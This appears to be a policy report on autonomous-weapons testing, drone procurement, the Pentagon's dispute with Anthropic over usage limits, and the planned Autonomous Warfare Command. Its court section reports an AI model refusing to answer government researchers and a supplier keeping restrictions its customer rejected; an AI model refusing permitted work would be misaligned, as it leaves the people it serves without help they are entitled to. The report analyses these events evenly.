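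### The cuts at the Pentagon's testing office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether American weapons work before troops receive them. Congress created the office in 1983, after failures of weapons such as the Sergeant York air-defence gun. The armed services run the tests, while the director approves the operational test plans for major programmes, judges the results and reports directly to the secretary of defense and Congress. Directive 3000.09 also lets the office decide what further testing an autonomous weapon needs when new software changes how it operates.

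On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut staff and any function the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results between January and June 2026. The auditors compared staffing records from before and after the order, interviewed officials in the office and elsewhere in the Pentagon, and reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that supplied the office with contract analysts and managed its test data.

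The order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) noted that only 106 of the original posts were filled. By January 2026 the office had 45 posts. Posts for overseeing land warfare fell from 19 to four, then rose to five. The reorganisation also abolished a directorate that handled emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

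The remaining staff told the auditors that they had to oversee more programmes, some of them in unfamiliar fields. They lacked expertise in subjects including electronic warfare, which is worrying because resistance to jamming is a main reason for buying autonomous weapons. A stoppage of contract work also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

The office oversaw 173 programmes in 2025, down from 265 a year earlier. Part of the fall came from programmes that had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, rather than from the loss of staff. The more serious gap in oversight may be in fast-track buying, which the Pentagon calls the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts. The law that defines the office's remit does not explicitly mention them, and staff feared that the services could use the fast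 track to avoid operational and live-fire testing. Officials conducting a senior review of a fast-track autonomous weapon might therefore see test evidence that no independent office had checked.

Hegseth argued that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But fielding an untested autonomous weapon can also increase operational risk, because a fault that testing could have caught, such as confusing ambulances with military trucks, may first appear in combat and endanger troops and civilians. Soldiers can also die because a useful weapon arrives late, and the services still have their own test organisations.

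GAO's evidence has limits too. Much of it came from staff who know the work best but who had lost colleagues and presumably want staffing restored. The auditors identified a greater risk that weapons would arrive with undocumented faults, but Defense News pointed out that they did not confirm a case of this happening. They made no formal recommendations, but asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track programmes and whether the director has enough authority over staffing.

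The 2026 defence act had already required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released in August, members of both armed services committees argued that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement and had given no analysis to justify the cuts. They also complained that by 31 July it had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from the office's website.

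### Testing earlier to deliver sooner

GAO's earlier audit, published in December 2025, suggests that speed and careful testing need not conflict. The auditors compared Pentagon policies with the methods of companies that bring complex products to market quickly, visited three military test organisations and read the plans of eight weapon programmes. Successful companies involved testers early, tested in repeated cycles, sought user feedback throughout and used digital twins, which are virtual copies of a product updated with data from the real one.

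Pentagon policies reflected these practices fairly well for software and urgent purchases, but mostly did not for major programmes and the fast track, which account for most weapons spending. The auditors found no sign that any of the eight programmes had put the practices into effect. GAO called testing the "canary in the coal mine". Programmes often blame tests for delays when the tests have only shown that the plans were too optimistic.

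Involving testers from the start suits autonomous weapons well, since they can ask for a stop function, a log of the software's decisions and access to training data before the contract is signed. Commercial practice is a weaker guide to how much evidence is enough. A company can release a basic product and improve it after customers complain, but improving a weapon later does not help people it has already attacked by mistake.

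GAO made 13 recommendations, mostly that the department and the services write these practices into policy. The Pentagon agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected one, which would have required testers to agree on a process for getting continuing feedback from users. GAO listed all 13 as open in March 2026, with most revisions due by the end of 2026 or 2027. In November 2025, Hegseth had ordered the department to reduce oversight of testing and simplify its requirements.

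### British trials and the Virtus drone

Britain's Ministry of Defence has not published the guidance in JSP 936, its AI directive, so outsiders cannot see what it tells project teams about the number of trials. Its exercises give some idea of what it does in practice. During Haraka Storm, an exercise in Kenya, Scottish infantry used the HX-2 strike drone and the Altra reconnaissance system for 18 days without direct support from the developer, the German company Helsing, according to Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya*. The account came from a Helsing employee who was there. Even so, trials like this are useful because ordinary soldiers are much better than company engineers at revealing confusing screens and procedures that are hard to remember.

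The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times, reported that Stark's Virtus missed both of its targets in front of British and German evaluators at the same exercise in 2025, and that one drone's battery caught fire on impact. An opinion article in The Spectator Australia reported four misses in four attempts across British and German trials. Stark replied that it had crashed drones a hundred times because that is how it develops them.

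Carsten Breuer, Germany's top military officer, later said that Virtus and the HX-2 had both shown a more than 90 per cent probability of destroying their targets in recent tests, according to UNITED24 Media. A drone with a true hit rate of 90 per cent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing four times in a row, so either Stark had improved Virtus or the later tests were different. Germany then ordered Virtus under a contract initially worth €269 million and potentially €2.86 billion.

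Breuer's figure is hard to judge without the number of shots. Ten hits in 11 shots would be 91 per cent, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could still be as low as about 64 per cent. The Spectator Australia put the HX-2's hit rate in combat in Ukraine at 36 per cent. If that is right, the tests left out much of what happens at the front. None of these figures measures how often either drone would attack something it should have left alone.

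### Failures in American trials

In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters reported that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers.

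In a May exercise, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril software shut themselves down because they were not following instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Sailors warned of a danger to life, according to dev.ua's *Miltech startup Anduril's autonomous weapon fails in combat testing*. Stopping is often the safe response to a fault, but a stationary boat in the path of other vessels is a hazard, as the July collision showed, so testers need to check what happens around a weapon after it stops.

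Anduril's Altius drones crashed twice in Air Force tests that November. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that one fell about 2.4 kilometres over a base in Florida. Anduril told Reuters that such incidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that failures were a natural and intentional part of testing. Both claims are plausible. A test programme in which nothing ever breaks is probably too easy, but a failure only helps if the engineers find the cause and the next trial is at least as hard. In April 2026 an uncrewed fighter prototype, the YFQ-42A, crashed just after take-off in California, and its maker paused test flights, according to Geekweek's *Katastrofa drona przyszłości. YFQ-42A spadł z nieba tuż po starcie* (2026).

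These reports all concern machines that crashed, stalled, collided or missed, and none describes a weapon that picked out the wrong kind of target. Such mistakes may be rare on test ranges, or they may go unreported because a misidentified truck shows up only in the test data, while a wreck or a fire is hard to hide.

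## Buying autonomous weapons at speed

A cheap drone can pass its tests and still be useless by the time soldiers receive it, because the enemy has changed its jamming. Armed forces are therefore trying to shorten the time between deciding they need a weapon and issuing it. The United States now runs competitions that lead directly to orders for tens of thousands of drones, while Britain and Germany buy in smaller numbers. The hurry has also made suppliers more important. In 2026 one supplier, the AI company Anthropic, sued the Pentagon after refusing to let it use Anthropic's software for lethal autonomous warfare.

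### Why ordinary purchasing suits drones badly

In a traditional weapons purchase, officials agree on a written requirement, request money in a budget that may be two years away, choose a contractor, supervise development and testing, and pay for production and upkeep over decades. GAO estimated in 2025 that major American programmes took almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. That may be tolerable for a submarine, which a navy keeps for decades and cannot easily replace if the design is wrong. But a small attack drone costs a few thousand dollars and flies once, and the enemy is constantly trying to defeat its radio and software. Ukrainian manufacturers sometimes change their drones within weeks.

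AI software also fits the old sequence poorly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials from Project Linchpin, the US Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, said five years of development followed by maintenance does not reflect the realities of AI. A target-recognition model needs new data, and so further development, for as long as troops use it.

Slow purchasing does allow time to write requirements, which give testers something to test against and let a buyer hold the seller to a promise. The Pentagon wanted quick results from Maven, which analyses imagery to identify potential targets for people to assess, so it initially funded the project without well-defined requirements. Maven officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not hold suppliers accountable for the weekly deliveries the project depended on. They are now adding performance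 requirements to the follow-on contracts.

### Replicator and the drone memorandum

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, the first big American attempt to buy autonomous systems quickly. She wanted several thousand cheap systems within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion over two budget years. By the deadline in August 2025, the armed forces had received only hundreds of systems.

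The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the systems the Pentagon chose were unreliable, while others were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different companies. Because of these problems, choosing weapons quickly did little good.

In a July 2025 memorandum on "drone dominance", Hegseth let colonels and Navy captains buy small drones themselves, and told the services to treat such drones as consumables, like ammunition, rather than as aircraft that a unit must account for individually. He also told the Army to equip every squad with small attack drones by the end of September 2026. The accounting change may matter as much as the funding, because soldiers who have to explain each lost drone will be reluctant to train hard with them.

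### From a competition to an order

The Pentagon launched the Drone Dominance Program in December 2025. It plans to spend about $1 billion on American-made commercial drones, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026). Officials set a mission and let companies show how well their drones perform it, instead of writing a detailed specification. The program holds competitions, called Gauntlets, about six months apart. Twenty-five companies entered the first in February 2026, and eleven won places on the leaderboard.

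ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* describes the second round. In June, 49 companies brought 79 systems to a qualifying event in Michigan. Those invited to continue had about five weeks to deliver 120 drones fitted with warheads, working with at least one maker of explosive payloads. In August, at Fort Carson in Colorado, the drones had to find and hit targets from 15 kilometres away or in confined spaces, with part of each run repeated after dark. Separate trials exposed them to electronic warfare and counter-drone weapons. The judges considered field performance, military operators' opinions, and how well each company's factory and supply chain kept up.

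The five-week delivery is a sensible part of the test because it shows whether a company can build more than a handful of good prototypes. The prize totaled $300 million, according to Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions*, with 8,000 drones for each first place and 7,000 for each second. The 60,000 drones cost an average of $5,000 each. The original plan was for the price to fall to about $2,300 by the last round.

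Two Californian companies won. Neros, which came first in the confined-space category and third in long-range strike, received orders for 14,000 drones. Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, received orders for 8,000. Neros says its Archer AI drone can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, which makes it semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

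Perennial said in a press release, quoted by Military Times, that its drones had delivered "precise, autonomous engagement", which leaves unclear whether an operator or the drones chose the targets. Buyers should find out, because a company could sharply increase the number of drones that select their own targets by changing the software on thousands already in service. The judging criteria that ExecutiveGov lists do not include how often a drone attacks something it shouldn't. This omission matters less while an operator chooses every target, but a competition for autonomous weapons would need to measure such errors.

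### What held deliveries back

| Effort | Goal | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Several thousand systems by August 2025 | Hundreds |
| Drone Dominance, first round | 30,000 drones | First batch accepted by June 2026; parts shortages reported in August |
| Drone Dominance, second round | 60,000 drones | Winners announced in September 2026 |
| Army squads | Attack drones for every squad by the end of September 2026 | 10,000 fielded and 30,000 more being fielded in mid-September |

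Announcements about drones can make progress look faster than it is. In June, *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported the department's announcement that 30,000 drones were "being delivered now". The same month, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the department had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more. Both statements can be true if "being delivered" includes drones that factories have not yet built.

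By August, component shortages were slowing deliveries from the first-round winners, Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. American law bars the military from buying drones with certain critical parts made in China, which dominates the supply of small motors and batteries. The rule makes sense for a force that might have to fight China, but it leaves many new companies competing for parts from the few suppliers they are allowed to use.

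The Army has made more progress in getting drones to its troops. Colonel Gregory Merkl, who directs its part of the programme, said in September that the drones already fielded and on their way were enough to equip every squad, according to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*. The remaining difficulty, Merkl said, is "getting everybody trained at the appropriate level".

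Frequent competitions with small orders let the Pentagon switch to a better design every six months, but a manufacturer needs large, predictable orders to justify a new factory. Buying 60,000 drones at once helps manufacturers but risks filling warehouses with a model the enemy has learned to jam. Dividing the order among several winners reduces that risk somewhat, and drones with replaceable radios and software would reduce it further.

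### Hegseth's argument that speed wins

Hegseth extended the same thinking to all military AI in a strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. The strategy requires the forces to become "AI-first" and sets up seven leading projects, each of which must report progress monthly and give a first demonstration within six months. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help with tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks.

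Hegseth's central argument is that military AI is a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The argument has some force, because a military that gives soldiers new software early learns sooner what works, and an enemy with faster drones will not wait for the Pentagon to finish its approval process. But Hegseth doesn't estimate either risk, and the comparison surely differs between a program that drafts supply orders and one that chooses targets.

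The strategy requires the Pentagon's chief AI office to measure how quickly projects deploy their products and how much people use them, but it doesn't require regular error counts. Project leaders who know their superiors will rank them by speed and impact have an obvious reason to concentrate on those. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Thirty days might be enough to check a writing assistant, but it is too short to run thousands of realistic trials of a targeting program.

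A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of things that hold up fielding includes testing and certification. Read literally, the board's power could extend to the senior review of autonomous weapons, which exists only in a Pentagon directive, and even to the department's own rule requiring legal reviews. The strategy mentions neither, and Directive 3000.09 lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review, so the board may have no such power in practice. The Pentagon could settle the matter by stating that the board cannot waive weapons reviews.

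In mid-2026 Hegseth also ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). As the title "direct reporting portfolio manager" implies, this official answers to the department's leadership instead of working through each service's purchasing office. This could help with some of Replicator's difficulties, since one person can insist that drones from different companies use compatible software. It also gives Congress and auditors one official to question. The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command followed in September.

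### British and German purchases

Britain plans to spend more than £5 billion on drones and autonomy. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 recommended signing contracts within two years for major platforms, within a year for upgrades to them, and within three months for commercial technology that the forces can use quickly. It also proposed spending a tenth of the equipment budget on novel technology. Separate timetables are more realistic than a general promise to be quick, because a warship and a quadcopter do not need the same scrutiny.

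Project ASGARD is the British Army's main attempt to work this way. It connects sensors, targeting software and strike drones from several companies so that a unit can find and hit targets faster. The army tried a first version in Estonia in May 2025, months after placing contracts. Buying a working combination of products in small quantities lets soldiers find faults before the ministry commits to a large order. It also means the ministry must decide who is responsible when one company's software recommends a target and another's drone attacks it.

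New suppliers still have trouble selling to the Ministry of Defence. In a January 2025 report on AI, the House of Commons Defence Committee argued that the ministry had to become a better customer for companies outside the traditional defence industry. Smaller firms struggled with slow contracts, security clearance and access to defence data. A start-up may run out of money during a year's delay that a large contractor could survive. Loosening clearance checks carries risks, though, because they are one way a ministry learns who owns a supplier and who can alter its software.

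Germany's parliament has more direct control over purchases. Its budget committee must approve any defence contract worth more than €25 million. In early 2026 the committee considered the Virtus order and one of similar size for the HX-2, with options that could have taken the total above €4 billion. Members reportedly approved the first orders but capped each company's contract at €1 billion, and wanted the ministry to come back to them before buying much more.

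This arrangement suits loitering munitions well. The first order is big enough to equip troops and start production, and the later decision can take account of how the drones perform and whether something better has appeared. The companies would prefer the whole amount at once. The spending cap does not control autonomy, however, because it doesn't limit what the software may do.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

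American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, much of it undisputed. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

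Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It could not see what military users asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut down a model after handing it over. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy then ordered officials to put similar wording in every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

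Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, telling the court that removing the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

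Pentagon officials replied that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the country fights, within the law, and that no supplier may add rules of its own. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, objected particularly to a proposal he said Anthropic had made at a December meeting, that the military should call the company in real time when it wanted an exception. His objection is understandable, since a commander might have to make that call in the middle of an attack.

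On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential.

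Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The company was formally designated a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

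### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in the spring and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

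On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It held that this law does not require a bad motive and depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought both laws require malicious intent.

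The two courts also weighed similar evidence differently. The appeals judges relied partly on an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency, and thought it reasonable to fear a refusal during combat. Lin had considered an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial version of Claude instead of the one for national security work, and noted that Anthropic had worked with the government to resolve it. An incident with the commercial version seems a weak basis for predicting how a military version would behave, although a commander who depends on a program has good reason to worry about any unexpected refusal.

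The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but it does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, since it had overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

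### The June memorandum and the power to end contracts

While the cases were still before the courts, President Trump set a broader rule in a national security memorandum of June 2026. The heads of the Pentagon and intelligence agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's AI policy. The rule also applies to subcontractors. Agency heads can make exceptions for national security reasons for up to a year at a time, but they must report each one in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

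The American government could already end most contracts for its own convenience. Officials now have orders to do so when the White House considers a supplier uncooperative, and must justify keeping that supplier. The memorandum does not define a "pattern of conduct", so a company cannot easily tell whether arguing over one clause in two negotiations would count.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that troops depend on. This is reasonable for any weapon, and Britain has similar worries about American suppliers. Anthropic would arguably have met the requirement, since it could not access a model after delivery. It is less clear whether a contractual ban on certain uses counts as preventing use. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that agencies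 will turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements, which may answer the question.

### Who sets the limits

In practice, the state can set the limits on its own weapons as long as it can find another seller. A company can refuse to supply the Pentagon, but it can't expect to keep a contract with restrictions that officials won't accept. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes the strongest argument for this arrangement. He says a company embedded in military systems cannot reserve "a private veto over lawful operations", because those who decide how to fight should answer to the public. Anthropic's executives are not elected, and a later chief executive could drop the limits that the current one defended.

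Restricting the Pentagon to "lawful" uses is a weaker limit than it sounds, because no American statute generally requires a person to approve each attack, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI, which agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, said its contract barred the use of its AI to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive requires only appropriate levels of human judgment, so that clause may rule out very little. If the public wants a firmer limit, Congress will have to set it, because contracts with suppliers cannot provide one for long.

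The dispute also combined a supplier's claim to decide what the military may do with a supplier's warning that its product is not reliable enough for a particular job. These would be better treated separately. The Pentagon had good reason to resist the claim, but buyers normally want such warnings and testers need them. Even if the courts eventually protect the supplier, other companies have now seen the government try to ruin one that gave such a warning publicly. The Pentagon could reduce the damage by requiring every AI supplier to disclose known weaknesses before sale, while leaving the decision about use to officials who must take responsibility for it.

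### Lessons that nobody writes down

Better contract terms would help with several of these problems, but the Pentagon does not systematically record which terms have worked. In an April 2026 audit of 13 AI purchases by the Pentagon and three civilian agencies, GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, because their policies did not require it. Officials told the auditors that they had to work out on their own how to buy AI, and that tested contract wording would help. In 2022 the Pentagon planned a toolkit with standard clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights, but it was still under development in September 2025.

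The sample is too small to represent all federal purchases, and only four of the 13 were military, but the examples are still informative. For the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle, one company proposed charging about $300,000 per vehicle per year to license software that helps with targeting. The Army calculated that the fees would exceed $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles, and refused. A less experienced buyer in another service might not recognize the problem with such fees until the vehicles already depended on the software.

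GAO recommended that the Pentagon change its policies to require officials to collect these lessons, including useful contract clauses, and share them with other agencies. The Pentagon agreed. Its drone competitions would be a good place to start, since each round ends with new contracts and another begins about six months later. A record of which drones failed, which suppliers delivered late and which clauses let the military obtain test data would cost little, and it would let officials buy faster next time without repeating mistakes.

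## Commands, specialists and operator training

Training is the main difficulty left in the US Army's effort to give every squad attack drones. Training will get harder as drones start choosing their own targets, because operators who used to aim the weapon will have to judge whether software has aimed it well. The Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous warfare and the services are creating specialist careers, but neither will necessarily teach operators when to distrust their weapons. In 2003, Patriot air-defence crews who had not learned this shot down two friendly aircraft.

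### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new combatant command, on 30 September 2026. Most combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces from all the services, cover one region, but this one would have a mission instead, like Cyber Command. Hegseth's memorandum gives it a four-star commander and its own staff, budget and authority to buy equipment, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The command would define what the services need in common and integrate the forces they provide "in support of geographic combatant commanders", so the regional commanders would presumably still direct the fighting. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service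 will also set up a component command.

Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit to become chief executive of Project Agincourt, the year-long effort to prepare the command. Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed systems, is chief operating officer. Hegseth wants West to handle money, scale and strategic risk, and Strasiser to concentrate on how the weapons work in combat. Giving an enlisted operator so much influence is promising because such operators usually first use a weapon after officials have settled its design.

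A memorandum that the two issued on 30 November sets these deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics;
- by 31 December, confer with Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a service;
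- by 7 January 2027, send President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander;
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can start doing its job.

A command could open by the last deadline even if Congress passes no new legislation. The National Law Review explains that the president can create a combatant command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate must confirm the commander and the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. If Congress does not pass any, the November memorandum says, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so the command could use powers delegated from elsewhere in the Pentagon.

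None of the reported milestones sets a standard for what an operator must be able to do. Two features of the plan make such a standard more important. MeriTalk reported that regional commanders will choose their own mix of systems, since a war in the Pacific would differ from one in Europe. An operator who moves between commands may have to learn a new set of weapons with different weaknesses. Project Agincourt will also judge weapons partly in exercises and combat, so some operators will be learning to use a weapon while the Pentagon is still finding out how well it works.

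### The Senate's alternative and doubts in the House

The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed something similar in June. Section 917 of its defence bill would permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, also under a four-star officer, with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. Its buying powers would be narrower, covering drone technology bought from marketplaces, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). A committee staffer said Replicator, the earlier drone-buying effort, had bought equipment without a coherent way to build units around it and deliver them to commanders. The staff expect the new command to hand that work back to the services eventually.

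| | Autonomous Warfare Command | Senate's proposed command | Army's new command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | All services | All services | Army |
| Head | Four-star officer | Four-star officer | Three-star general |
| Buying | Seeks its own budget and buying powers | Own budget, limited buying powers | A separate Army office buys |
| Testing | Exercises and combat help decide what to expand | Authority to run operational tests | Trials in the Army's corps |
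| Status in early December 2026 | Planned for October 2027 | In the Senate's bill only | Renamed from an existing command in October |

Giving the command its own test authority could speed up trials and get soldiers' complaints to the people who can fix the weapon. It would also make one commander responsible for both spreading autonomous weapons through the forces and finding their faults. That is a poor arrangement unless the Pentagon's independent testing office, which has lost most of its staff, can check the results.

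The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) asks the Senate to drop the proposed command and argues that engineers should develop drones alongside the aircraft, submarines and armoured vehicles they will work with. It quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who wrote that a separate command would complicate targeting and communications and create gaps that enemies would exploit. The association has a stake because it supports the Air Force and Space Force, and the letter also thanks the senators for protecting the Air Force's fighter fleet. The objection is still a good one, because a supervisor who reports to one headquarters while watching a drone that supports a battalion under another may not know where that battalion's soldiers are.

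In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*, which draws on Defense One's interviews, Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says that combatant commands normally operate forces. He thinks an agency that develops systems and hands them to the services would suit the purpose better, and that having the command take over drone operations for all the services would be "a very bad idea". Other critics expect duplication. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, pointed out that Hegseth has promised to cut the number of four-star officers by a fifth.

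Money may be a bigger obstacle than organisation. The administration asked for about $54 billion for the group that is to help launch the command, and put the request in a separate $350 billion package. Myers (2026) reported this in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* and expressed some doubt that the package would pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, has since said that a package of that size "is not going to happen", according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. He thought a version with around $100 billion for defence had better prospects. Senate appropriators added $3 billion for the group to the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is less than 6 per cent of the request.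 A Pentagon spokesperson told The Daily Beast that earlier tax legislation already funds the expansion of unmanned systems.

Rogers has also signalled doubts about the command itself, and its support in the annual defence bill looks tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so a Democratic Senate will probably consider the command's first nominee. Senators could use the hearing to ask how the nominee would train operators, whatever they think of how the command is organised.

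### Specialists or every soldier

The Army has moved faster than the Pentagon as a whole. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to create the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Two weeks later General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, said that an existing headquarters, the Futures and Concepts Command, had taken that name. The command will develop ways of fighting with autonomous systems, including long-range artillery, tanks and vehicles that clear obstacles.

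The Army's corps will test different kinds of unit, according to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026). I Corps will test an autonomous artillery and missile battery and a watercraft company, III Corps an armoured reconnaissance company, V Corps a company that breaches obstacles, and XVIII Airborne Corps aerial companies for surveillance and transport. The tests are useful for training as well as equipment, because nobody yet knows how many people such a company needs or what ranks they should hold.

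Telle also ordered the Army to add specialists to every unit that could use them. Enlisted soldiers can become tactical drone specialists (15X). Warrant officers, technical experts who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers, can become robotics technicians (390A), and the first of them started in October. Army special operations developed the technician job to plan robotic operations, manage expendable drones and deliver them to soldiers at the front, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army is planning for a new robotics technician MOS*. Senior technicians were also meant to advise commanders, who may need to know, for example, whether a munition will mistake a grain truck for a missile launcher.

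A third career field, 49B, is for officers who specialise in AI. It opened to volunteers in January 2026 and offers graduate-level training and practice with AI systems (Sampson, 2025, *Army stands up AI, machine-learning career field for officers*).

While creating these jobs, the Army closed its 600-member experimental drone battalion in Europe less than a year after launching it. In September a bipartisan group of lawmakers asked how the Army would keep learning from Ukraine without it. Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander of US Army Europe and Africa, replied that Ukraine and Russia had built whole drone forces, while the American approach was "to accelerate learning across all units", according to Military Times' *LaNeve to industry* (2026).

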